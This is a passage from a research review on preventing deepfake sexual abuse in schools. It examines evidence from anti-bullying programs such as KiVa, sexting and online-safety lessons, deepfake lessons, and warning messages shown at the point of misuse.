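The Finnish psychologist Christina Salmivalli and her colleagues later studied what other children do during bullying. Hutchings, Pearson and colleagues (2025), in *Participants' Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds*, describe the four bystander roles in her model. Assistants join in but follow the bully's lead. Reinforcers laugh or shout encouragement. Outsiders stay neutral, which the victim may take as approval. Defenders comfort the victim, tell the bully to stop or fetch an adult.

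In this model, bullies want attention and status, and assistants and reinforcers supply both. So if a program persuades enough classmates to stop laughing and joining in, bullying no longer earns the bully status, even if the bully's character doesn't change.

Adults help by responding to every confirmed incident the same way. Students who report bullying and students who bully can then both expect adults to act. With clear rules, teachers also don't have to improvise.

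### The Olweus program and KiVa

The Olweus Bullying Prevention Program was the first well-known program of this kind. Each school sets up a committee of staff, parents and local people. It also trains its staff, adopts rules against bullying and launches the program at a school-wide event. Adults keep a closer watch on places where bullying tends to happen. Staff also work directly with known bullies, victims and their parents.

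KiVa came out of Salmivalli's research at the University of Turku, with funding from the Finnish government, and about 90% of Finland's comprehensive schools adopted it. In the universal part of the program, teachers give ten 90-minute lessons over a school year, often split in half. The lessons move from recognizing emotions and working as a team to recognizing bullying and opposing it safely. Children watch videos, act out scenes, play computer games and develop class rules. Posters and a parents' guide explain the program, and staff on playground duty wear bright KiVa vests. Each school learns from an annual anonymous survey how much bullying its students report.

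The other part deals with individual cases. An adult who suspects bullying records the incident and passes it to a team of two or three trained staff. The team checks it against the definition of bullying and sends ordinary quarrels back to the school's usual procedures. If the incident qualifies, the team holds scripted talks with the children involved to get a commitment to stop, not necessarily an admission of blame. One or two weeks later, the team meets the children again to check whether things have improved.

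Hutchings and colleagues report that this process ended the bullying in 78% of cases and reduced it in another 19.5%. KiVa's *Research in Finland* reports that 98% of victims who talked to a school team felt their situation improved. Neither result has a comparison group, and some of the bullying would have stopped anyway.

### The size of the effects

*Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) pooled 100 evaluations for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews. On average, programs reduced bullying of others by 18–19% and victimization by 15–16%. If 55 of 200 children would have bullied someone without a program, about 45 would with one.

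The true effect may be smaller. Fewer than half of the evaluations were randomized, and the largest effects came from designs that compared, say, this year's fifth-graders with the previous year's fifth-graders at the same school. If bullying was already falling, this comparison would make the program look more effective than it was. This may partly explain why evaluations of the Olweus program found about 29% less victimization in Norway, where evaluators often used that design, and about 11% less in the United States. Most evaluations also relied on children's own reports, so a program might change what children say without changing what they do. *Effects of ACT Out! Social Issue Theater on Social-Emotional Competence and Bullying* cites a review limited to rigorous randomized trials, which found an effect on victimization of only 0.09 standard deviations.

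*What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?* (Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues, 2022) combined the original data on individual students, which makes it easier to see who benefited. The researchers found 36 eligible studies, received data from 13 and could use 10. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of programs that involve bystanders, but could pool only three for each of the prevalence figures below.

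| Review | Evidence pooled | Bullying others | Being a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffney and colleagues | 100 evaluations | Odds ratio 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) | Odds ratio 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) |
| Hensums and colleagues | 39,793 students in 10 studies | Odds ratio 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.71 to 0.83) |
| Bezerra and colleagues | 3 studies per outcome | Risk ratio 0.75 (0.60 to 0.95) | Risk ratio 0.63 (0.40 to 0.99) |

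Figures below 1 mean less bullying, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. All three reviews found that these programs help on average, but they include some of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were independent.

### KiVa in British primary schools

*The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa) in UK primary* (2024) reports the largest randomized trial of KiVa so far. The researchers randomly assigned 118 primary schools in England and Wales to KiVa or to their usual practice. In spring 2021, 11,111 children aged 7 to 11 answered the first survey on tablets while a researcher read the questions aloud, and 9,981 answered again a year later.

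The main outcome was the share of children who said they had been victims at least two or three times a month. It fell from 20.3% to 17.7% in KiVa schools and from 21.6% to 20.7% in the others. After adjustment, children in KiVa schools had 13% lower odds of being victims (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.78 to 0.97), or about two fewer victims per 100 children.

KiVa cost £20.78 more per child than usual practice in the first year and £1.65 more in later years. If it results in two fewer victims per 100 children, a school pays roughly £1,000 for each victim prevented in the first year, and less than £100 a year afterwards if the effect lasts. These costs exclude staff time spent on individual cases.

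The 13% reduction is well below the 30% in the Finnish trial, and an earlier trial in 22 Welsh schools found no clear benefit. The researchers point to the pandemic, which disrupted training and kept many staff and children away. Schools had also used the program for less than a year by the second survey. The researchers add that ordinary anti-bullying work in British schools may have been better than expected. Trials in the Netherlands and Italy found larger reductions than the Finnish one, which counts against the explanation that KiVa works less well outside Finland.

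The trial also tested whether bystanders changed, and the results only partly fit Salmivalli's model. Hutchings and colleagues found that fewer children in KiVa schools than in the other schools described themselves as bullies, assistants or reinforcers. But more described themselves as outsiders, and the odds of being a defender were 24% lower. If children had just been giving the answers their lessons approved of, more should have called themselves defenders. It seems more likely that some children stopped encouraging bullies without starting to help victims. The evidence on bullies themselves is less clear, because the groups did not differ on a separate question about how often children had bullied others.

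Programs elsewhere have also had trouble getting students to defend victims of bullying. Bezerra and colleagues found no reliable effect on defending, although an older review of 12 studies found a small one. According to *Implementation Strategies for a Technology-Based Bullying Bystander Intervention (STAC-T)*, up to 80% of students say they have witnessed bullying, but only 20–30% of witnesses step in, partly because they do not know what to do.

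### Why programs fade in adolescence

Anti-bullying programs seem to lose their effect at about the age when deepfakes become a problem. Yeager, Dahl and Dweck (2018), in *Why Interventions to Influence Adolescent Behavior Often Fail but Could Succeed*, report an analysis comparing age groups within the same studies. The average effect was 0.13 standard deviations through seventh grade and 0.01 from eighth grade on. Data from Hensums and colleagues show a similar pattern for bullying others. The odds ratio was 0.71 for children under 12, and their figures imply about 1.0, or no effect, for older students.

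An earlier Campbell review (Farrington and Ttofi, 2009) concluded that programs worked better for students over 11. That review compared different programs given to different age groups, so a stronger program for older students could look like an effect of age. Comparing age groups within the same study avoids this problem, so the later finding is more convincing.

Yeager and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because teenagers care more about their status after puberty and are quicker to feel that an adult is treating them as a child. A lesson that tells 15-year-olds how to behave may therefore put them off. In one experiment, adults who heard respectful wording ("you might consider taking the medicine") swallowed 60% more Vegemite, chosen for its unpleasant taste, than those who were told to "just take the medicine." The difference was larger among people with high testosterone, which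 rises at puberty. This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment didn't test teenagers or school lessons. Older bullies may also be harder to reach because their habits are more settled.

Some programs have used teenagers' interest in status. In 2016 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues reported an experiment in 56 New Jersey middle schools. In half of them, chosen at random, small groups of students designed their own campaigns against conflict. Those schools had about 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict over the year, and the effect was greater where the groups included more of the students others paid attention to. This result came from school records rather than students' own accounts. In Italian high schools, a program called NoTrap! trained students to moderate an anti-bullying website and lead workshops. Victimization fell by about 37%, but the schools were not randomly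 assigned and the fall in bullying others was not reliable.

The risk of harm also seems greater with older students. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* describes a review of 16 bullying evaluations in which three found small gains among students aged 15 and older, and five had mixed results that included harm.

### Assemblies and students who already bully

Hensums and colleagues found signs that school assemblies and closer playground supervision may backfire with students who already bully others regularly. In programs with these components, these students reported more bullying afterwards, compared with students who had rarely or never bullied. Both components are easy to add, and most schools that worry about deepfakes will think of an assembly first.

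They suggest several explanations. Public attention might anger bullies by exposing them, add to their reputation for power, or show them new ways to bully. Assemblies may also teach students what counts as bullying, so bullies report more bullying without doing more of it.

The finding is worth further research but is too weak to justify dropping assemblies. The result held when the researchers removed any one study, with a single exception. But they were exploring many combinations of components and students, and their statistical correction allowed for about one in four findings to be false. Nobody randomly assigned programs to include assemblies, so other differences between programs could be responsible. The estimated overall effects of assemblies and supervision are identical, almost certainly because the same programs had both, so the analysis can't show which of the two caused the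 problem, if either did. It also relied on what the program manuals prescribed, which may differ from what the schools did.

A second warning sign from the same analysis is even weaker. Programs that dealt with bullies without punishing them seemed to do worse than programs with no set disciplinary method, but removing any one of four studies changed the result. The finding also fits poorly with KiVa's good results, since KiVa lets its teams use a no-blame approach.

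An evaluator can follow up on this lead with little extra work by recording, before the program starts, which students have already bullied others or made a fake image, and reporting their results separately. Meanwhile, a school can move the discussion into classrooms and speak to known offenders in private, where they have no audience.

### Victims who remain

A program that reduces bullying may leave the remaining victims feeling worse, which researchers call the healthy context paradox. *A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* describes a Dutch trial that provides some of the best evidence. One analysis of the trial covered 4,356 children aged about 9 in 99 schools. After a year, KiVa schools had less bullying, but the link between being a victim and feeling depressed was stronger there than in control schools. Victims in KiVa schools also had lower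 self-esteem.

The published figures imply a small difference in depression between KiVa and control schools, about a tenth of a standard deviation among children who said they were victims several times a week. Random assignment can't show what caused the difference, because the program changes which children are still victims. If KiVa resolves the easier cases first, the victims left in KiVa schools will be the harder cases, and they might have felt worse at any school. The analysis adjusted for earlier symptoms, but that solves only part of this problem.

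Researchers have found the same pattern without any program. Yun and Juvonen (2020), in *Navigating the Healthy Context Paradox*, found it among 1,373 South Korean middle-school students. Hoffmann, Basa and Kollár (2026), in *When healthy classrooms hurt*, asked 915 Hungarian students to name their friends, the classmates they liked least and those who were victims. Victims had fewer friends and were disliked by more classmates, especially in classes with less bullying. But in *Can Lower Levels of Classroom Victimization be harmful?*, a study of 2,613 Chinese seventh-graders, the pattern appeared when students reported their own victimization but not when classmates named the victims. Perhaps children with low mood are more likely to see themselves as victims, and make up a larger share of self-reported victims in classes where bullying is rare.

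Victims in classes with little bullying may blame themselves. They also have fewer fellow victims to befriend, and other children may fear becoming targets if they befriend a victim. In *The Role of Defending Norms in Victims' Classroom Climate Perceptions*, victims felt that they belonged less in classes where students commonly defended victims. This did not happen where the defenders were popular, possibly because popular students are better placed to help.

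This is a reason to keep supporting the victims who remain, and to measure how they are doing as well as how many there are. It doesn't justify tolerating more bullying, since children who were often bullied before a program started tended to benefit the most in the data of Hensums and colleagues.

### Bullying online

Cyberbullying resembles deepfake abuse more than playground bullying does, but there is less evidence on it. Gaffney and colleagues excluded programs aimed only at cyberbullying. Bezerra and colleagues could pool only two studies of cyberbullying others, and the result was consistent with anything from a large benefit to considerable harm (risk ratio 0.93, interval 0.61 to 1.40). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions to decrease cyberbullying perpetration*, which covers the Asia-Pacific region, found small reductions that could be due to chance.

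Larger reviews are more encouraging. In 2021 Joshua Polanin and colleagues pooled 50 studies of school programs, with 45,371 students, and found small reductions in cyberbullying others (about 0.18 standard deviations) and in being cyberbullied (about 0.13). Another meta-analysis found that online victimization fell by 14–15%, close to the figure for bullying in general. School programs probably reduce cyberbullying a little, but most of these studies dealt with insults, rumors and exclusion rather than sexual images, which can do lasting damage after being shared once.

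### A whole-school response to deepfakes

None of these trials counted deepfakes, so we can only infer how well their components would work against them. The bystander model fits best when the maker of a fake nude shows it to other students.

| Role | Bullying in a playground | A fake nude of a classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Joins in once the bully has started | Supplies a photo or recommends an app |
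| Reinforcer | Laughs or cheers | Asks to see the image, praises it or forwards it |
| Outsider | Looks away | Says nothing in the group chat |
| Defender | Comforts the victim or fetches an adult | Tells an adult and checks on the victim |

Persuading reinforcers to stop would take away some of the maker's reward. It would also directly limit the harm, because the image spreads less when fewer students forward it. The British trial suggests that a program can persuade reinforcers to stop more easily than it can turn students into defenders.

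Schools need at least one defender, though, because they can't respond to an image that no adult knows about. Suppose ten students in a group chat see a fake nude and each has a 5% chance of telling an adult. If they decide independently, the chance that an adult finds out is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Raising each student's chance to 10% raises that to about 65%. In practice, friends influence each other and all ten may stay silent for the same reason, so the gain could be smaller. Still, a program could meaningfully raise the chance that an adult finds out even if most witnesses still do nothing.

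A set procedure for adults should also carry over from bullying to AI misuse, and schools can adopt one without waiting for students' attitudes to change. Unlike the leaders of Elliston Berry's school, a trained team modeled on KiVa's would know who takes the report, how to record it without copying the image, who contacts the victim's family and who sends the removal requests. The team would meet the victim again a week or two later and check whether the image had resurfaced.

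KiVa's procedure would need two changes to handle fake nudes. The school team first checks whether an incident meets the definition of bullying, which requires repetition, so it might send a single fake nude back to the ordinary procedures. The school should treat any such image as serious from the first report. The no-blame talks would also need to change, because they suit quarrels among 8-year-olds better than an act that may be a crime. Once staff have met their legal duties, they might still have a similar conversation with students who only received or forwarded the image.

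Other components look less useful. Supervising the playground does little about an image that a student makes at home on a phone. Withdrawing the audience can't deter someone who makes images only for private use. When an image comes from an anonymous account, or its maker attends another school, the team can't talk to the maker, and the students who spread it may never have had the lessons. The team can still support the victim and ask platforms to remove the image.

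Age is another obstacle. The British trial covered children aged 7 to 11, but Thorn's figures on making deepfakes cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, and ordinary programs have had little effect on that age group. A high school might do better to recruit students others already look up to, as the New Jersey experiment did, and let them decide how to say that sharing these images is contemptible.

Telling a school that about 98 in 100 teenagers have never made a fake nude could discourage the few who might, but it may also make things harder for a girl who has been targeted, because she could take it to mean that almost nobody else has gone through this. Staff can tell her privately that other students have been targets too and that she did nothing to cause it.

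## Sexting and online-safety lessons, and whose conduct they address

Many school lessons about sexual images imply that the victim helped to cause the harm. They grew out of worry about sexting, the exchange of sexual messages, photos or videos by phone or online, and they mainly advise students not to send them. That advice addresses the person who might be harmed. A lesson can instead address the person who might do harm, or the classmates who might pass a picture on. Designers choose whom to address before they write any content, and that choice limits which behavior the lesson can change.

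| Whom the lesson addresses | Typical advice | Effect on a real nude that a boyfriend forwards | Effect on a deepfake nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who might be harmed | Don't send pictures | Prevents it, if she follows the advice | None, because the maker doesn't need a nude from her |
| The person who might do harm | Don't make, demand or share sexual pictures of others | Prevents it, if he follows the advice | Prevents it, if he follows the advice |
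| The person who might pass it on | Don't forward it, and tell an adult | Limits the spread | Limits the spread |

### Advice for the person in the picture

Sexting campaigns have mostly addressed the sender. Nicola Döring (*Consensual sexting among adolescents*, 2014) examined ten of them and found that they relied on frightening scenarios and recommended complete abstinence. Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues (*Youth Internet Safety Education*, 2020) found similar messages in school programs. Students hear that they will lose control of a picture, may lose a job or a college place because of it, and may face charges for making it. Nobody had tested whether these messages work. Teenagers interviewed about such lessons said they already knew the warnings and took little notice.

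The advice at least makes sense for pictures that a teenager takes and sends, but it fits deepfakes badly. The boys at Westfield High School needed only ordinary photos of the girls. A teacher could extend the advice and tell girls to post fewer photos or make their accounts private, but the girls would give up a good deal for little protection. The likely maker is a classmate, who may already follow the account and can take a photo in the corridor.

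Lessons for possible targets can still help a victim after the event, but they can't do much to reduce the number of fakes. Saleha, Widiasih and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a school-based educational video intervention*, tested one such program in Indonesia. They showed 36 girls at one high school about 75 minutes of video, in six parts, on topics such as grooming, digital safety and the law. One aim was to reduce the girls' motivation for sexting. Afterwards the girls knew more about online sexual violence and were more aware of it than 33 girls at another school, but their attitudes were no different. The researchers did not assign the schools at random. No boys took part, so the program could not directly influence any who demanded or shared pictures.

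Some campaigns have changed their audience. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of research on image-based abuse, describes criticism that "Megan's Story," an Australian video about the risks of sexting, blames the girl in it. An article on Transforming Society, a site about social research, contrasts this kind of campaign with two newer videos. "Sam's Story" treats sharing without consent as the problem, and "Jarrod's Story" is about challenging friends who pressure someone for pictures or forward them.

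In *(Don't) Look at Me!*, an experiment on how people view sexting images, men who believed that someone had shared a picture without consent spent relatively longer looking at the body. The researchers want campaigns to stress, especially to men, that such sharing is wrong. Their result suggests that telling viewers a picture was shared without consent will not by itself make them look away.

### Animated videos in Malaysia

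The most careful trial of a sexting lesson tested one that addressed the sender. In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Based Digital Animated Video Intervention to Reduce Intention*, Mansor and Ahmad (2023) recruited 300 unmarried students aged 18 to 24 at a public college in Malaysia, where sharing obscene material is a crime. They randomly assigned the college's 12 diploma programs either to watch five animated videos totaling 24 minutes or to wait until after the study.

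The videos followed the prototype willingness model, which holds that young people often take risks without planning to, because an opportunity arises and they are willing to go along. They are more willing if they think well of the kind of person who takes those risks. The videos therefore covered the harms of sexting and how to avoid risky situations, and also portrayed people who sext as having bad character.

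Over three months, willingness to sext fell by 0.40 standard deviations and intention to sext by 0.23 in the video group relative to the control group. Knowledge and attitudes also changed in the intended direction. But the researchers did not ask whether students had sexted, so intention and willingness served as proxies for behavior.

These substitutes were weak here. The willingness questionnaire had 12 items scored from 1 to 6, and the median total before the videos was 12, the lowest possible. At least half of the students therefore could not score any lower afterward. The published estimates also imply that about 70% of the gap between the groups came from rising scores in the control group, and the rest from falling scores among students who saw the videos. The videos may have prevented a similar rise, but students who had just heard that people who sext have bad characters also had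 a reason not to admit that they might do it.

Teaching students the negative portrait of people who sext could also harm victims of deepfakes, because classmates who believe a fake nude is real may apply that portrait to a girl who never sent anything.

### A Greek program for people who send and forward

Touloupis (2024), in *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, tested a program aimed much more at the people who do harm. The program adapted TABBY, a European program against cyberbullying, for 15-year-olds in nine Athens schools. Teachers with eight hours of training gave eight hours of lessons over four weeks in November 2022. The lessons started from a video, "Joke or Serious Crime," in which someone shares half-naked pictures of a female student. Classes then discussed consent, the law, gender stereotypes and healthy ways to handle sexual thoughts, and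 drew up rules.

The 131 students in the program and 149 controls reported how often in the past year they had sent sexual material to make someone feel bad, received material that made them feel bad, or forwarded other people's pictures to embarrass them. The scores below appear to be sums of four answers, so they would range from 0 to 12.

| Behavior | Program: before, just after, six months later | Control: before, just after, six months later |
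|---|---|---|
| Sending | 1.49, 1.01, 1.08 | 1.39, 1.41, 1.37 |
| Receiving | 1.43, 1.03, 1.02 | 1.44, 1.39, 1.40 |
| Forwarding | 1.31, 1.02, 1.04 | 1.14, 1.11, 1.16 |

This is the only one of these studies to report a fall in sexual-image misuse itself, and the fall seems to last, but the timing of the questions casts doubt on it. Students took the "just after" survey in mid-December, when only about two weeks of the past year it covered had come after the lessons. Even if the program had stopped all sending at once, the yearly score should have barely moved, yet it dropped by a third. Much of that drop must reflect a change in how students answered, perhaps because they had become ashamed to admit what they had done or had come to define it more narrowly. The survey six months later is more informative, but about five of the twelve months it covered still came before or during the lessons.

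The fall in receiving is also odd, because what a student receives depends on other people. The fall could be real if the senders were classmates in the program. Touloupis does not explain how students ended up in the program or the control group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study is a reason to run a larger randomized trial that asks about the past month.

### Google's Be Internet Awesome

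Online safety lessons, often called digital citizenship, cover passwords, scams, privacy and kindness as well as sexual risks. Google's Be Internet Awesome, a free course for children aged about 8 to 12, has five lessons with discussions, role play and online games. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers randomly assigned American elementary schools to teach the course or to wait. They analyzed data from 1,072 pupils in grades four to six at 14 schools, who answered a second survey 6 to 12 weeks after the course ended.

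| Outcome | Odds ratio, program against control |
|---|---|
| Knew what "catfishing" (using a false identity online) means | 1.99 |
| Knew what a "digital footprint" is | 2.09 |
| Recognized the signs of a safe website | 2.07 |
| Felt able to deal with someone being mean online | 1.34 |
| Felt able to deal with something upsetting online | 1.54 |
| Had harassed someone online in the past month | 1.96, but could be chance |
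| Privacy habits, asking a parent for help, civility | No reliable difference |

Knowledge and confidence improved, but the behaviors the course was meant to change did not. Of these outcomes, harassment is the closest to deepfake abuse. It was defined as making rude comments, spreading rumors, or posting a picture the pupil knew might upset someone. The odds of harassment were higher in the program schools, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.9 to 4.1. This result is compatible with no effect or considerable harm, but hardly with a useful reduction.

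The evidence of harm is weak. Several schools dropped out of the study or the analysis, and pupils in the remaining program schools were older and more likely to have phones at the start. The researchers adjusted for grade and earlier answers but not for phone ownership. Two control schools also taught their own internet-safety lessons, which would tend to hide any benefit of Google's course.

### Separate lessons or existing programs

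Finkelhor and colleagues think that much of this teaching is based on a mistaken picture of online harm. They compared the messages of online-safety programs with research on six dangers, including cyberbullying, sexual exploitation and sexting. Programs commonly warn that people online may not be who they claim to be and that children should never meet them. Yet more than two-thirds of the adults arrested in the United States for internet sex crimes against actual children already knew the victim offline. The victims were typically teenagers won over by an older person's attention and romance. Some offenders lied about their identity or motives, but this was not the main method, so the usual warning often doesn't address the danger. *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* similarly finds that dating partners pose more risk than strangers of pressuring teenagers to send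 pictures, while much prevention work still concentrates on strangers.

Finkelhor and colleagues recommend adding online topics to programs against bullying, dating abuse and sexual abuse. They point out that researchers have tested these programs far more thoroughly than online-safety programs. They also argue that online and offline harm often involve the same people and risk factors, and that offline harm is generally more common. In one pooled estimate, 15% of young people had been cyberbullied and 36% had been bullied face to face.

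The argument about shared causes fits school deepfakes well, since the maker and the victim are often classmates. The argument about evidence is weaker. The evidence for anti-bullying programs is strong, but they seem to lose their effect at about the age when deepfakes begin. Programs against dating abuse, which are closer in subject, have changed knowledge and attitudes but have not been shown to reduce abuse. Moving a deepfake lesson into such a program would allow more time and practice, but its effect on behavior would still be unproven. Facebook and the World Health Organization paid for the review. Its conclusion that most of the problem lies offline suits a social media company, though the researchers declared no conflict of interest and their figures on acquaintances come from police cases.

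AI image tools create new excuses that older lessons on sexting may not answer. Those lessons teach a boy not to betray someone who trusted him with a picture. A boy who makes a fake nude of a girl can tell himself that she never trusted him with anything, that the body isn't hers and that everyone knows it's not real. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* presents a six-item measure of such beliefs and argues that they encourage people to watch, make and share deepfakes. Lessons set within dating relationships may also fail to address a boy who has hardly spoken to the girl.

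Finkelhor and colleagues accept that some skills, such as avoiding fraud and hacking, are specific to the internet, so the two positions are compatible. A school could teach consent and respect in a longer relationships program and spend one session on the excuses people make for deepfakes. Nobody has compared this combination with a stand-alone deepfake lesson.

### What tests of deepfake lessons have found

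The best evidence on a deepfake lesson comes from University College Cork in Ireland. *Deepfake/Real Harms* (2026), by the psychologist John Twomey and colleagues, reports three preregistered experiments that tested a ten-minute online exercise with 1,628 people.

University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* includes an exercise in which participants read three stories. In one, a friend of the participant puts two people from their social circle into a fake intimate scene as a joke. The participant "likes" it, learns that the pair have left the group chat, and writes an apology of at least 15 words. In another, a family friend named Doug puts a woman he has a crush on into pornographic videos for his own use, and the participant writes to him to explain why this hurts her. In the last, the participant passes on a deepfake, shared by friends, of a celebrity whom many people consider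 an acceptable target.

Most participants will never make a deepfake and may resent a lecture that assumes they might. This design avoids that problem by having everyone take part as a bystander, while anyone tempted to make a deepfake still reads answers to his own excuses.

The exercise reduced belief in deepfake myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or create the images. The intention to watch was still lower between one week and one month later. Some of the immediate effect may come from people repeating what they had just read, since they read that a joke can still be harmful and are then asked whether they agree that jokes are harmless. The lasting effect on watching is harder to explain that way. But these are again intentions rather than behavior, so the title of the university's announcement, *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images*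 (2026), is too strong.

The experiments also tested adults, not schoolchildren. University College Cork's *Our Intervention* page describes the researchers' plan for a trial in secondary schools. They would probably have to rewrite the stories for 13-year-olds, because in them Doug confides in people while drunk and uses adult videos. In *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration*, Twomey argues both for teaching schoolchildren and for reaching men who admit to making deepfakes or intending to. Those men are hard to reach because they are unlikely to volunteer for a lesson on empathy, whereas a school lesson reaches future makers along with everyone else.

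*Effect of a digital sexual violence prevention education program* (Oh and Ahn, 2025), a small Korean study, comes closest to a controlled test in schools. The researchers assigned four fifth-grade classes by drawing lots. Two classes (27 pupils) had four 40-minute lessons on digital sexual violence, which the researchers defined to include making deepfakes. The other two (20 pupils) had ordinary health lessons. Knowledge rose, as did pupils' confidence that they could help as bystanders. "Self-protection behavior" did not improve, but that measure consisted of three questions with right and wrong answers, so it tested knowledge of what to do.

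A study of 47 pupils could not have detected a change in misuse. In a Korean government survey, 0.22% of students said they had committed or suffered digital sexual violence in the past year. At that rate, one would expect about 0.1 cases in a group that size.

No controlled trial published by December 2026 appears to have tested whether a deepfake lesson leads school students to make or share fewer deepfake images. Work in Britain is also at an early stage. Anglia Ruskin University's *Preventing Technology-Facilitated Violence and Deepfake Sexual Abuse* describes a school prevention project that is holding focus groups.

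### Shame and staying silent

"Don't send pictures" lessons may also discourage victims from asking for help. If a school has taught that sending a picture is foolish and possibly criminal, a girl whose picture is being shared has to admit that she sent one before anyone can help her.

Victims often stay silent, partly out of shame. In one analysis of 2,522 incidents of image-based sexual abuse that victims had kept to themselves, the most common reasons were fear of getting into trouble with family (54%), embarrassment (53%) and a belief that they could handle it alone (45%). *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, published by ASCL, a British association of school leaders, found that young people almost never reported such abuse to platforms, parents or schools. Participants wanted schools to stop blaming victims and lecturing students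 in assembly.

Several researchers blame the lessons for part of this silence. *A legacy of fear-based messaging*, an article from the University of Surrey, criticizes the British campaign "Think Before You Share" for urging young people to seek help while implying that victims should have known better. *How Are Consensual, Non-Consensual, and Pressured Sexting Linked to Depression and Self-Harm?* argues that young people will talk about problems with sexting only if they are sure that nobody will judge or punish them. *It's 2020* (Galoustian, 2020) describes the work of Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja, who would teach teenagers to sext more safely, arguing that abstinence-only sex education failed. But this advice is still aimed at the sender, so it protects against deepfakes no better than abstinence does.

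It is unknown whether the lessons cause the silence. Sexual pictures embarrass even people who have never had a lesson about them, and none of these sources compares reporting among students who did and did not hear the abstinence message. The nearest controlled evidence is the trial of Google's course, in which encouraging children to talk to an adult did not lead more of them to ask their parents for help. This shows that help-seeking is hard to increase, but not whether a shaming message reduces it. A trial could test this by teaching some classes not to send pictures and others not to share other people's, then asking victims in both groups whether they had told anyone.

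A student may be afraid to report a deepfake of herself even though she has done nothing that a lesson warned against. She may expect adults to doubt that the picture is fake, or to ask what she sent and to whom. A teacher can reduce that fear by telling the class that the school will help anyone who appears in a sexual image, real or fake, and will not start by asking how it came to exist. This promise also covers students who sent a real picture, so the school has to check its own rules and the local law before making it. A student who reports a real picture and is then punished will warn others not to report.

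## Messages shown at the moment of misuse

A point-of-use message is a warning or offer of help that appears when someone is about to misuse a tool or service. It could reach people who are no longer thinking about an earlier campaign. For example, a boy who hears in September that fake nudes hurt people may have stopped thinking about it by March, when he has a classmate's photo and an app that can make one. Police forces, search engines and researchers have tried such messages against several kinds of online misuse. The messages have stopped some people where they appeared, but there is much less evidence that total misuse fell.

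A warning that appears only when someone tries to open a nudify app mostly reaches people at risk, whereas a lesson goes mostly to students who have never made a fake nude. The warning can also make users feel more likely to be caught, because it suggests that someone has noticed what they are doing. Deterrence depends more on that feeling than on the severity of the punishment. The warning can also offer an immediate alternative, such as contacting a confidential helpline.

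Criminologists call this approach situational crime prevention. It is based on the idea that an offense depends on the opportunity as well as the person, so changing the situation can prevent it even if the person stays the same. The drawback is that only those who control the place where the opportunity arises can use this approach. A search engine, an app store or an AI company can put a warning on an app, but a school can't.

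### A decoy website in Australia

The trial closest to deepfake abuse concerned men who might share sexual pictures of women. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) used a functioning men's fitness website that they had built for research. They drew visitors to it with social media ads aimed at Australian men aged 18 to 22. A fake advertisement on the site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

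Over seven months, 528 of roughly 28,900 visitors clicked on the advertisement, and a computer randomly assigned each to one of three groups. The control group went straight to the front page of the supposed pornography site. The other two groups first saw a full-screen warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One of these groups also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and police arresting him. Anyone who clicked "enter" on the front page read that the site was down for maintenance, so nobody shared anything.

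| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the group | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Continued past the warning | No warning shown | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter the site | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |
| Absolute reduction | | 17 points | 22 points |
| Relative reduction | | 28% | 37% |

The absolute reduction is the difference between a warned group's attempt rate and the control group's 60%, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by 60%. The text warning prevented about one attempt for every six men who saw it, though the confidence interval for the absolute reduction runs from about 5 to 29 percentage points. The animation's additional five-point reduction could be due to chance.

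The wording of the warnings may not explain the whole reduction. Men in the warned groups had to get past an extra screen, and an extra click puts some people off regardless of the message. A control group with a neutral screen would have shown how much of the reduction came from the interruption alone.

An earlier trial on the same fitness site suggests that wording may matter too. Its advertisement promised pornography with women just over the legal age, a lawful stand-in for illegal material. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programs, reports that 73% of the control group tried to enter, against 48% of men who read that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. Warnings about harm, also full-screen, had smaller effects that could be due to chance. CrimeSolutions rates the approach "Effective" based on these two trials.

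Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) reported in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* that messages encouraging men to get help worked as well as threats. Between 35% and 47% of warned men tried to enter a similar decoy, compared with about three-quarters of controls. But this trial and the first may share a control group, since both control groups were the same size and the published odds ratios imply the same 73% entry rate. If so, the trials support each other less than two separate experiments would.

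None of these trials could follow the men who left, and some may have gone to another site. In the image-sharing trial, others may only have been curious about the pornography and had no picture to upload, so the number of uploads the warning would have prevented is unknown. Prichard and colleagues reply that keeping a curious man off such a site still removes an occasion on which he might decide to share something, which is reasonable if he doesn't find another site.

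Offenders sometimes respond to a warning by moving elsewhere. In *'Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You'*, Daniel Nettle and colleagues put large warning signs above bicycle racks at three high-theft spots on a university campus. Thefts there fell by 62% over the next year but rose by 65% on the rest of the campus. Moving is even easier online, where another site may be one click away. But fewer offenders may move after a warning that an act is a crime, because it applies wherever they go next, while the bicycle signs implied that someone was watching those particular racks.

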